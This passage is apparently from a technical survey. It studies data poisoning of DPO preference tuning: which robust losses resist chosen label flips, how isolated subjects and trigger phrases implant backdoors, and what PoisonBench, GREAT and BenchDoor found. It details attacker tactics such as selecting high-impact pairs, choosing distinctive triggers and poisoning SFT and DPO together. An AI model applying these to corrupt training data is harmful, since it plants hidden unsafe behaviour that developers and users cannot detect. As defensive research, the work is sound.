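The risky household task is more troubling because the assumption roughly holds there and the model still reverses. A clean model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.90, so a flipped label has probability 0.10, which squares to 0.01. Only 1 percent of all labels are flipped, far below the limit of one half that Fujisawa and colleagues set. But their assumption covers only models close to the clean one. Training starts from a margin of zero, where the squared probability of every label is 0.25. The minimum of the poisoned loss is on the opposite side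 of zero from the clean model, and there the honest labels are the ones with low probability.

This spoils the method's other use, finding mislabeled pairs. Suppose the trained model assigns a probability near 1 to every label outside the subject. Inside it, the model follows the poisoned majority, assigning probabilities near 1 to the 120 labels for the unsafe answer and near 0 to the 80 for the safe answer. The formula for the clean share then gives 99.2 percent, which implies 80 wrong labels. The method marks the 80 least likely labels, which are the honest ones for the safe answer. A developer who removed those pairs would be left with 120 pairs on the subject, all favoring the unsafe answer and 100 of them planted by the adversary. Even plain DPO would then learn an unlimited preference for the unsafe answer.

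### Two histories, one dataset

No change to the loss can fix this, because flipping most of the labels on a subject produces the same dataset as honest labelers with the opposite opinion. The 80 to 120 split could have arisen in two ways. In the first, 90 percent of the 200 honest labels favor the safe answer, and an adversary flips 100 of those. In the second, nobody interferes, and the labelers prefer the unsafe answer 120 to 80. Whichever answer the trained model favors, it misrepresents the labelers in one of these cases.

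Anyone reading the pairs would guess the first history from some knowledge of household chemicals. A loss computed only from margins doesn't include that knowledge. On a subject such as phone brands, even a careful reader might not be able to guess.

A known flip budget K narrows the possibilities only for subjects with many pairs. With K = 100, an honest count anywhere from 0 to 180 could produce a recorded count of 80. Each flip changes the lead by two, so a recorded lead must exceed 2K to prove which side had the honest majority. With K = 100, a subject with 200 pairs or fewer cannot meet this condition, even if its recorded labels are unanimous.

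Two theorems express the same limit for classifiers. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that classifies each group of similar examples using only that group's labels. If an adversary flips more than half of a group's labels, the learner must misclassify the whole group. Fewer flips are enough if some labels already favor the wrong answer, which is why 81 out of 200 suffice on the household task.

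*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* proves a version for added examples. If a dataset of n examples consists of k groups, an adversary can find at most n/k additions that change the result of every learner of this kind more often than not. For 10,000 examples in 50 groups, that is at most 200 additions.

The paper also says that a varied and carefully annotated validation set can get around its theorem. Building one takes labor, and the developer has to know which groups an adversary might choose, but it can require few labels. Suppose trusted people relabel ten random pairs from the household subject. If 90 percent of honest labelers favor the safe answer, there is a 99 percent chance that at least seven of the ten labels will favor it. If only 40 percent do, the chance is about 5 percent. Checking 50 subjects this way would take 500 labels, but it would work only if the developer had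 divided the data into the right subjects.

### Where robust losses do help

Robust losses can still help a great deal against chosen flips below the local threshold. If the adversary flips only 60 labels on the household subject, plain DPO's preference for the safe answer drops from 90 to 60 percent. Under the sigmoid loss or Hölder-DPO, the remaining 120 to 80 majority still produces a model that favors the safe answer as strongly as training permits. If the developer trains long enough for a reduced lead to take effect, an adversary has to flip more labels than half the honest lead to gain anything lasting, which takes many flips when the lead is wide.

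The assumption that the model learns each subject separately is also too pessimistic for many models. Suppose that 1,000 related pairs, on other risky tasks, have clean labels favoring the safe answer by 900 to 100, and that the model uses a single safety feature for all of these subjects. The combined labels then favor the safe answer by 980 to 220. The sigmoid loss follows the majority and is unharmed by the 100 flips. Plain DPO learns a margin of 1.49, down from 2.20, and the household subject no longer reverses under either loss.

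Real models usually have more features than that. If we add a second feature that marks only the household subject and has the same size as the safety feature, plain DPO fits both sets of pairs exactly. Its margin is 2.20 on the related tasks and −0.41 on the household task, which the related pairs no longer protect.

The sigmoid loss does much better in this case. At the start, the related pairs have a lead of 800, against a lead of 40 in the other direction for the poisoned subject, so the shared feature grows quickly and raises the household margin. Once that margin is high, the flipped labels become improbable under the model and lose their weight. With small training steps, the household margin is about 3.8 when the related pairs reach a margin of 4. A model that reversed the household task would still have a lower loss, but the household margin would begin to fall only after about 100,000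 times as much training.

The discount that preserved the poison earlier protects the honest preference here, because a redescending loss tends to preserve what the model learns first about a subject. The outcome therefore depends on what moves the subject's margin away from zero. In a log-linear policy, the first step moves that margin through two contributions: the lead on the subject's own labels times the squared length of its feature vector v, and the lead on every other kind of pair times that pair's overlap with v. In the example, the related pairs contribute 800 and the subject itself contributes −80, or −40 for each of its two features.

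The protection disappears when the overlap is small. If the safety feature were only a twentieth as strong in the household pairs, the related pairs would contribute 40 and the subject slightly more than 40 in the other direction. The flipped labels would then outweigh the related pairs from the first step, and the sigmoid loss would magnify the result. An adversary therefore does best with a subject that has little in common with the rest of the data, or with a trigger phrase that the model learns as a separate feature.

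Gupta and colleagues flipped two thirds of the labels in one group of a small synthetic classification dataset. The boundary drawn by logistic regression barely moved, because correctly labeled neighbors held it in place, but a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

The experiments included 1,626 attacks on census-style records, internet comments and celebrity photographs. At the same flip rate of two thirds, the largest models lost more accuracy on the attacked groups than the smallest models, by 89 percent on the records, 45 percent on the comments and 22 percent on the photographs.

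Group size also mattered. Every attack on the smallest groups of comments and photographs failed, with average accuracy losses of only 4 and 9 points respectively. Attacks on the largest groups succeeded in every model. The models differed most on groups in between. On 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, the smallest language model, BERT Tiny, lost 2 points of accuracy and the larger BERT Medium lost 82. All of these models are much smaller than those developers now tune with DPO. If larger models continue to be more vulnerable, clean pairs about other subjects will give a targeted subject less protection.

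Poisoning can also do more damage when more of the network is trained. In one test on film reviews, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* added as many mislabeled reviews as each attacked group contained. The five worst-hit groups lost an average of 2.9 points of accuracy when only the last layer of the language model BERT was trained, and 12.9 points when the whole network was trained. A log-linear policy corresponds to training only the last layer, so a robust loss that holds up in that setting could still fail in ordinary preference tuning, where the model can build new features for the poisoned subject.

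## An experiment that ran the same losses on random and chosen flips

In their paper on defending DPO, Yang and colleagues trained plain DPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and two other losses on the same preference pairs and varied only which labels were wrong. rDPO came closest to the clean model when the flips were random. When an adversary chose the flips, rDPO did worse than plain DPO, and in one condition its deviation from the clean model was almost four times as large.

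### Four versions of one dataset

The training set held 160,000 pairs from Stanford's Reddit-based dataset. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, which stayed fixed during training. The policy was log-linear, so training could adjust only 384 weights. The embedding model read at most 256 tokens, and in 35,256 pairs the two responses had identical features, probably because a long prompt filled the window. Those pairs couldn't affect the policy, whatever their labels.

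Every run started from the same reference policy, which Yang and colleagues had fitted to the clean labels with a penalty that kept its weights small. One version of the dataset kept its clean labels, and each of the other three had 48,000 labels (30 percent) flipped.

For the random condition, the researchers chose the flipped pairs at random and repeated the draw ten times. For the highest-impact condition, they flipped the 48,000 pairs whose two responses had the most different features. These flips move the gradient the most, but the researchers didn't choose them to move it in a particular direction.

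The targeted condition used the greedy search from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper on attacks. The target was as far from the reference policy as the clean DPO result, but in the opposite direction. The 48,000 flips canceled all but 9.4 percent of the gradient opposing the target. Only 42 percent of them were among the highest-impact pairs, because the search picks flips by direction and ignores their size.

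### Distance from the clean policy

The experiment scored each trained policy by its distance from the policy that plain DPO learns on clean labels. For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, the researchers listed 100 candidate responses: the two from the pair and 98 drawn at random from the training data. A log-linear policy assigns each candidate a probability. If π* is the clean policy and π the one under test, the distance for a prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

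Σ π*(y|x) log [π*(y|x) / π(y|x)]

with the sum running over the 100 candidates. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly.

In an example with two responses, the clean policy prefers one of them 73 percent of the time. If the tested policy prefers it 50 percent of the time, the KL distance between the policies is 0.11. If the tested policy reverses the preference and prefers it only 27 percent of the time, the distance is 0.46. The reversal is twice as large a change in probability, and it makes the distance about four times as large because KL distance grows roughly with the square of the change.

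Yang and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't directly show how good the responses are. It also favors losses that, like rDPO, aim for the exact probabilities DPO learns from clean labels. A loss that ranks every response correctly but learns larger margins would still score above zero. Because the score is an average, a narrow attack can have little effect on it. Reversing a 73 percent preference on 1 percent of prompts would add less than 0.005.

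### What happened to each loss

The table gives the KL distance at the end of training. Lower is better.

| Loss | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

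rDPO's correction worked under random flips, with a quarter of plain DPO's deviation. It had done no better than DPO in Fujisawa and colleagues' language-model tests, but this experiment had more data to average over, with more than 400 pairs for each adjustable weight.

The reference policy, where training starts, is about 20 away from the clean policy, measured as the distance between their weights. This is halfway to the targeted attack's goal, which is 40.3 away. Plain DPO ended 25.2 away under the highest-impact flips and 30.7 away under the targeted ones. Scaling its KL distances by the square of these weight distances puts the reference policy's KL distance at roughly 0.10 to 0.12. Training moved plain DPO closer to the clean policy under random flips but farther away under both chosen attacks.

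Each attack with chosen flips uses one fixed set, and the targeted attack has only one goal. The small gap between rDPO and Dr. DPO in the last column could easily reverse with another target, but the gap between either method and plain DPO is much larger.

### Past the attacker's own target

rDPO and Dr. DPO are meant to resist bad labels. Under the targeted flips, the weights trained with them ended 54 to 58 away from the clean policy, farther than the 40.3 the attacker had aimed for.

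The amplification factor explains much of this for rDPO. At an assumed flip rate of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so rDPO moves the policy about 2.5 times as far from the reference as plain DPO does, as long as margins are small. After random flips, this restores the clean distance.

The chosen flips reversed the direction of movement. If the policy moves along a straight line through the reference, plain DPO ended about 5 units past the reference on the wrong side under the highest-impact flips. Multiplying that movement by 2.5 predicts a KL distance of about 0.26 for rDPO, and the measured value was 0.304. For the targeted flips, the same calculation predicts 0.66, well below the measured 1.079. The factor of 2.5 rises when margins are larger, which probably explains part of the difference.

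Yang and colleagues attribute rDPO's failure to its noise model, since the correction cancels only flips that occur independently and at random. They gave rDPO the true overall flip rate, so a wrong estimate of that rate can't explain the failure.

Dr. DPO's result fits the discount described earlier, which gives more weight to labels the model already agrees with. In the highest-impact condition, every flipped pair strongly influences the policy from the first step, when all margins are zero. After that, the discount gives more weight to the flipped labels, as Yang and colleagues also explain. The batches held 25,600 pairs, so small batches can't explain the failure here, though they might in Fujisawa and colleagues' tests.

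With no flips, Dr. DPO ended at a distance of about zero from the clean DPO policy, which is puzzling. The experiment set its temperature τ to 1, where the loss has the same minimizers as the sigmoid loss and should learn larger margins than DPO even from clean labels, so it should have ended some distance away. For this control, Yang and colleagues turned rDPO into plain DPO by setting its flip rate to zero, and they may have done something similar to Dr. DPO. If so, part of its distance of 0.082 under random flips could come from larger margins with the right ranking.

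The experiment did not include Hölder-DPO, whose default training loss is symmetric, like the sigmoid loss. The results for Dr. DPO at τ = 1 are therefore the closest available guide to how Hölder-DPO would perform.

### Two losses that barely leave the start

Xu and colleagues designed WDPO and KLDPO for a different problem, where a model's users have different preferences from the people who labeled its data. Both losses train against the worst distribution within some distance of the observed one. For that distance, WDPO uses the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far probability has to move, and KLDPO uses the KL divergence.

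Their scores stayed between 0.089 and 0.107 in every condition. The reference policy scores about the same by the estimate above, so the scores may be stable mainly because a policy trained with these losses learns little from the labels, flipped or not, rather than because the losses resist attack.

The formula for WDPO supports this. In the log-linear setting, it adds a penalty to the DPO loss that equals

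2ρ × average of σ(−z)² × (distance from the reference)²

with ρ set to 0.01 and β to 1. Near a margin of zero, σ(−z)² is 0.25, so the penalty is 0.005 times the squared distance. Clean DPO travels about 20 units, and going that far would cost WDPO roughly 2. The DPO loss itself starts at only 0.69, so even a perfect fit to the labels couldn't pay for the trip.

KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how far the loss lies above the batch average:

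weight = exp[(loss − average loss) / 0.05], with a maximum of 10

The losses of a label and its reverse differ by exactly the margin z. At a margin of 0.2, a label that contradicts the model weighs e^4, or 55, times as much as one that agrees with it, if the cap doesn't apply. More than 98 percent of the labels on similar pairs would have to agree with the model for the margin to stay at 0.2. Reddit votes rarely agree that often, so the policy stays near its starting point.

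Dr. DPO's formula also comes from the KL divergence, but unlike KLDPO, it gives more weight to labels that agree with the model. At the same margin and τ = 1, a label that agrees with the model weighs 1.22 times as much as one that contradicts it. Dr. DPO uses a favorable reweighting close to the original data distribution, while KLDPO uses the most unfavorable one. Terms such as "divergence-based" and "distributionally robust" cover both, so a developer can't tell from them whether a loss amplifies or discounts labels that contradict the model.

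How well a loss that keeps the policy near its starting point performs depends on how good that starting point is. Here the reference policy was trained on clean labels, which a defender with a poisoned dataset wouldn't have. The same applies to the paper's regularized defenses, which also hold the policy near the reference.

### Smaller flip budgets

Yang and colleagues present the 30 percent rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They also repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on three datasets, using 6,000 training pairs from each dataset and three random seeds. All policies started from zero weights, so the attacker's goal was the exact opposite of the clean policy. The search first chose flips for the 30 percent attack, and the smaller attacks used the earliest flips in that sequence.

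The table gives results for plain DPO. The KL distance in this test compares only the two responses in each held-out pair, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above. The last column gives the share of the target gradient that the flips did not cancel, as a range over the three datasets.

| Labels flipped | Reddit data | Anthropic data | UltraFeedback | Gradient left uncanceled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
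| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 67–70% |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 48–52% |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 24–27% |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.071 | 10–17% |

At a 5 percent flip rate, plain DPO stays fairly close to the clean policy, but its distance of 0.015 is still more than random noise would cause. Spread evenly over all pairs, that distance could lower a 60 percent preference to about 51 percent, while random flips at the same rate would lower it only to 59 percent.

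The numbers are low partly because the attacker is trying to reverse every preference, which means overcoming the whole dataset, and 300 flips out of 6,000 cancel only about a third of the opposing gradient. Attackers with narrow goals face much less opposition, so the sweep provides little evidence about them.

The attack may also be weaker than it could be. As printed, the search ranks pairs by the absolute value of their alignment with the remaining target, so it can pick flips that point directly away from the target. Skipping those pairs should do more damage with the same budget.

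The sweep covered plain DPO and the paper's own defenses but not rDPO, Dr. DPO, WDPO or KLDPO. rDPO's disadvantage should shrink at low flip rates if the developer knows the rate, because its amplification factor is only 1.11 at 5 percent. Dr. DPO has no setting for the flip rate, and its temperature would discount contradicted labels as strongly at low rates as at high ones.

### Tests on language models

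All of these results come from policies with frozen features. Yang and colleagues also trained a small network with eight hidden units on top of such features. A 30 percent targeted attack moved plain DPO 0.213 away from the clean policy on this network, but they did not run the other published losses on it. Two studies have compared robust losses under chosen flips while training language models.

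In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026; a different Yang) tuned the 1-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 on short texts about emotions. They generated eight continuations for each prompt, scored them with a reward model that scored fear higher than anger, and paired the best with the worst. They then flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest score difference, and measured how often the trained model preferred the right response on clean test pairs.

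rDPO again did best under random flips. Dr. DPO did well against the largest-difference flips at low rates, which seems to conflict with its poor result on Yang and colleagues' highest-impact flips. The two attacks pick different pairs, however. A large difference in reward means that the right answer is obvious, so a flipped label looks implausible and a loss that discounts implausible labels can recognize it. A large difference in features means only that the responses are unlike each other, and people may still be evenly divided between them. The lower flip rates and the different measure may matter too.

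At higher rates the best method was Jian and Yang's own loss, TPO, which adds a penalty of ρ times the margin to the DPO loss whenever the margin is positive. If a share p of the labels on some kind of pair favors one response, TPO learns a positive margin for that response only when p(1 − ρ) exceeds one half. With ρ = 0.2, the margin is exactly zero when p is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. On the household task from the previous section, where chosen flips left 80 labels for the safe answer and 120 against it, the model would be indifferent instead of favoring the unsafe answer. It would also lose honest preferences when the labels are this closely divided.

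Jian and Yang used clean validation data to choose the settings for every loss, but a defender may not have such data. They also capped rDPO's assumed flip rate at 0.2, although the true rate went up to 0.4. Their chosen flips were the strongest individual contradictions and weren't coordinated to produce a particular behavior, so the test is closer to the highest-impact condition than to the targeted one.

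*PoisonBench* (2024) tested a more coordinated attack on Llama-2-7b, reversing the labels on pairs that carried a trigger. It measured attack success as the drop in helpfulness or harmlessness when the trigger was present, and averaged the two:

| Loss | Attack success | Normal behavior without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 93.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 95.4 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 95.7 |
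| IPO | 22.7 | 88.4 |

rDPO gave almost no protection. It was slightly worse than DPO on helpfulness, at 37.7 versus 37.2, and 3 points better on harmlessness. IPO, which pulls every margin toward a fixed value so that the model can't become ever more confident, resisted best, although nobody designed it for noisy labels. *PoisonBench* suggests that it overfits less. Its model also behaved less normally when the trigger was absent, so some of the attack's effect may have spread to ordinary prompts.

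## Flips tied to a trigger phrase in language models

A trigger phrase lets an attacker create an isolated subject in the data instead of having to find one. Suppose a phrase occurs in 212 of 42,537 prompts, and every label on those 212 pairs favors the harmful response. The flip rate is 0.5 percent in the whole dataset and 100 percent among prompts with the phrase. Even if honest annotators label every other pair correctly, none of those pairs shows how the model should respond when the phrase appears.

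### What a model learns from a few hundred trigger pairs

The model could still behave as usual on prompts with the phrase. In a log-linear policy, a feature that only records whether the phrase is in the prompt has no effect, because it has the same value for both responses and cancels in the margin. To respond differently when the phrase appears, the model needs a feature that combines the phrase with the response, such as "safe answer to a prompt with the phrase". A full network can learn such a feature during training.

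A preference dataset might contain 10,000 ordinary pairs, with 90 percent of the labels favoring the safe answer, and 200 trigger pairs whose labels all favor the unsafe one. The model has two features of equal size, one for safe answers in general and one for safe answers to prompts with the trigger. Plain DPO learns the general preference quickly. The model then prefers the safe answer on the trigger pairs too, contrary to their labels, so each of these pairs has an influence weight above 0.8. Training on them changes the weight of the trigger feature until the preference on those prompts reverses. The reversal takes about ten times as much training as learning the general preference. Researchers call a behavior implanted this way a backdoor.

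Under the sigmoid loss, the general preference protects the trigger prompts much as the related tasks protected the household task. The flipped labels lose their influence before the trigger feature grows much. The backdoor would start to form only once the margin on ordinary prompts reached about 35, which would take an impractical amount of training.

This result changes if the trigger feature is more than about six times as large as the general feature. The trigger pairs then determine the model's preferences on triggered prompts from the first step, and the sigmoid loss preserves the backdoor. A loss that discounts improbable labels can therefore either block or preserve a backdoor, depending on which pattern the model learns first.

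Clean pairs can also help the attacker. Without the 10,000 ordinary pairs, the 200 trigger pairs would teach the model to prefer unsafe answers everywhere, because nothing in the data would tie that preference to the phrase. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this effect in language models and an image classifier in *Homeopathic Learning*. A small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to implant a backdoor alone, but implanted one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

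*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately while fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as an agent. Over 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and adding clean data didn't prevent them. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behavior often appeared without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to notice. These models learned from example answers instead of preference pairs, so the threshold of 750 may not carry over, but the result is a reason to state an attacker's budget as both a count and a percentage.

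### Triggers that need only flipped labels

Most trigger experiments on preference data also add the trigger to the prompt, which an attacker who can only flip labels can't do. That attacker has to choose a phrase that already appears in some prompts and flip most of those prompts' labels, as on the household task. An inserted phrase avoids this because it has no existing honest labels.

In image classifiers, changing labels alone can implant a trigger that never appears in a training image. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack called FLIP that does this. FLIP first trains models on a dataset with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change during training. It then searches for labels on the clean images that steer a new model along the same path. In one test with 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on pictures of trucks, and 1,209 of the new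 labels were "deer".

FLIP can choose among many wrong classes for each image, while a preference label has only one alternative. The attacker also needs the clean dataset and enough computing power to train models on it. None of the language-model studies below tested this kind of attack on preference pairs.

### Two attacks on 21 models

*PoisonBench* ran two trigger attacks on 21 open-weight models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All the models were trained with DPO, and both attacks added a short everyday question to the end of the poisoned prompts.

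In the content attack, GPT-4o-mini rewrote preferred responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, without flipping any labels. The attack affected 3 percent of Anthropic's public data. Attack success was the increase in how often the trained model mentioned the target when the trigger was present, compared with a model trained on clean data.

The second attack swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or likely to follow instructions when the trigger appeared. It favored pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality, because those swaps are harder to spot. This also makes losses that discount implausible labels less effective, since a swapped label on a close pair is still plausible.

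Average success in the content attack ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Success also varied between targets for a single model. With the trigger, Llama-2-7b mentioned Trump 96 points more often, but Tesla only 4 points more often. Results of the swapped-label attack varied much less, with average drops of 13 to 31 points. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, but honesty never fell by more than 12.

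Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average success of the content attack rose unevenly from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, but in the Yi family the largest model was the least vulnerable.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's wording. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, success was 6 points with the everyday question and 94 with a phrase unrelated to the rest of the prompt. This fits the log-linear example, in which a trigger works better if its feature stands out. The swapped-label attack lowered Llama-3-8b's helpfulness by 48 points with the exact trigger used in training, but by only 2 to 19 points with six paraphrases of it.

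However, models could extend a trigger that followed a pattern to new cases. In one test, the clean prompts included the year 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned prompts included 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, the score was 28 and 32, respectively.

*PoisonBench* also varied the poisoned share in the content attack from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the mention rate. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the line is

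log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of responses that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share. It predicts a mention rate of 0.06 percent without poison, 0.25 percent at r = 1 percent, 4.5 percent at r = 3 percent, and 79 percent at r = 5 percent.

*PoisonBench* concludes from this that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. For this target, however, the fitted line implies only a small change, with a 0.1 percent share raising the mention rate from 0.06 to 0.07 percent. The line also can't hold at every share, since the same model's fit for Trump gives a mention rate of 189 percent at a 3 percent share. Because the dataset had a fixed size, these tests can't separate the effect of the poisoned share from that of the number of poisoned examples. They also cover only edited responses, and the relation may differ for flips.

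### Five preference losses against the same trigger

The comparison of losses tested only Llama-2-7b, using the swapped-label attack on Anthropic's data. As the previous section described, IPO resisted best on the average of the two goals, and rDPO did about as well as plain DPO. The table gives the goals separately, in points. "Change without the trigger" is the difference from a clean model on ordinary prompts, in either direction.

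| Loss | Helpfulness lost with the trigger | Helpfulness change without the trigger | Harmlessness lost with the trigger | Harmlessness change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 0.3 |

IPO's advantage on helpfulness is hard to interpret because the model trained with it also changed most on ordinary prompts. If that change was a loss of helpfulness, the trigger itself lowered the IPO model's score by only 8 points, compared with 25 for DPO and 29 for rDPO. In that case, IPO mostly failed to confine the damage to prompts containing the trigger, which makes an attack easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. The harmlessness results are easier to interpret, and on them the IPO model lost about 7 points less than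 the DPO model.

*PoisonBench* describes rDPO as more vulnerable, even though it was designed for noisy labels. The paper's numbers support this only for helpfulness, where the gap with DPO is half a point. rDPO assumes a single flip rate, which doesn't fit an attack that reverses nearly all the labels on trigger prompts and none elsewhere.

This is the closest available test of robust losses against triggers in a trained language model, and it covers only one loss designed for random flips. It omits Dr. DPO, Hölder-DPO and the sigmoid loss, and the log-linear example suggests that these are the losses whose results are uncertain.

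*LLM Hypnosis* also compared two losses in its attack through user feedback, which had no trigger. The researchers first used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes, then replaced it with DPO on 2,000 pairs, 10 percent of them poisoned. The effect was about the same, and they concluded that the weakness comes from learning relative preferences rather than from one particular loss.

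### Selected pairs and random pairs

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by searching for the pairs that would do the most damage, which the tests in *PoisonBench* didn't do. They used the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. In the trigger attacks, they added the trigger to a prompt and swapped the two responses.

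To select pairs, they trained a model on clean labels and ranked the pairs by their margin under it. Reversing the labels of the highest-ranked pairs contradicts the clean model most strongly, so plain DPO gives these pairs the most weight. The table shows the results for Llama 2 after five epochs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses to trigger prompts from 1 to 5. The reward gap is the difference in a clean reward model's scores between responses with and without the trigger.

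| Pairs poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 selected pairs, got the same GPT-4 rating as poisoning 4 percent chosen at random, though the attack was somewhat weaker on the reward gap. The random results are noisy, since the GPT-4 rating fell by half a point between 4 and 5 percent, but the advantage of selected pairs is more than half a point at every share from 0.5 percent up.

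Flipping labels without adding a trigger was far less effective, because a general shift toward harmful answers has to overcome the unflipped labels on every topic. Flipping a selected 25 percent of pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50 percent, and even randomly chosen pairs with a trigger were more effective than selected pairs without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider poisoning 25 percent of the data impractical and conclude that developers should check prompts for tampering.

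The selected pairs depended on the model. Llama 2's set barely overlapped with those of the other two models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent. An annotator who doesn't know which model will train on the data would therefore lose much of the advantage of selecting pairs.

Other ways of choosing which examples to poison may work better. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found that different sets of poisoned examples, of the same size and drawn from the same pool, gave success rates from 3 to 80 percent on Llama-3-8B. Those experiments used ordinary fine-tuning with example answers. A search method, SAILS, raised success by an average of 30 points over the strongest existing ways of choosing influential examples. Testing a defense against one random set of poisoned pairs can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

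Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned pairs with methods from image classification. One looks for examples that stand out in the model's last layer, but the poisoned pairs did not stand out from the clean ones even when 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. Another groups examples by their gradients, but the only groups that were mostly poison had one to five members, too few for removing them to matter.

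### Newer models and attacks on two training stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trigger attack on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. They also appended a phrase and swapped the responses in randomly selected pairs from the same part of Anthropic's data. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning the DPO data alone reached 100 percent success only when they poisoned 2 percent of the pairs.

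The attack needed less poisoned data when supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model copies example answers, was poisoned too. Adding the same trigger to about 22 of that stage's 4,500 refusal examples (0.5 percent) brought the success rate close to 100 percent with no more than 1 percent of the DPO pairs poisoned. When the DPO data was clean, the trigger from fine-tuning stopped working almost completely.

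This complicates any test of a robust DPO loss, because the margin measures change relative to the reference model, which here is the poisoned model from the earlier stage. A developer who measures how many flips a loss can withstand with a clean reference would overestimate its protection for a reference that already contains a dormant trigger. Sanderson and colleagues did not vary the DPO loss, so it isn't known whether a robust one would keep the earlier trigger inactive.

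### Emotional triggers

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give harmful answers whenever an angry user made a violent request. They generated more than 5,000 angry sentences, chose a representative subset, added it to violent prompts and reversed the preferences, so this attack again changed the prompts as well as the preferences. The poisoned share was 1 or 10 percent.

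The table shows the share of harmful answers to violent requests from Llama-3.1-8B. "New angry sentences" did not appear in training.

| Share poisoned | Trigger in the training data | Harmful answers with the training trigger | Harmful answers with new angry sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One rare word | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| 1% | 100 angry sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| 10% | One rare word | 87.4% | 51.2% |
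| 10% | 2,000 angry sentences | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The model that had learned only the rare word still gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. Training on angry sentences added about 24 points at 1 percent and 34 points at 10 percent. These increases are a better estimate of the trigger's effect than the full success rate. Harmful answers to ordinary inputs were also common, at 24 to 28 percent.

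An attacker who can only flip labels could select angry prompts instead of writing them, because real prompts already contain anger. The flipped labels would have to outweigh the honest labels on other angry prompts, and a broad trigger makes this harder because more clean pairs share it. Dutta and colleagues tested six existing backdoor defenses on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B with 10 percent of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded 80 percent of the time without a defense and 54 to 76 percent of the time with one.

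### A learned preference may not show up in the output

A model can learn a trigger without changing what it writes. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two models with DPO on Anthropic's data, with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. The responses were written for the attack, so it edits text rather than flipping preference labels.

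| Model | Poisoned pairs ranked as the attacker wants, before DPO | The same, after DPO | Negative answers about AI on new prompts, before DPO | The same, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another. It can make a negative answer a million times more likely than its neutral counterpart, but the model will still usually write something else if both are very unlikely. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the target answer, implanted triggers with 82 to 100 percent success, though on different tasks and models.

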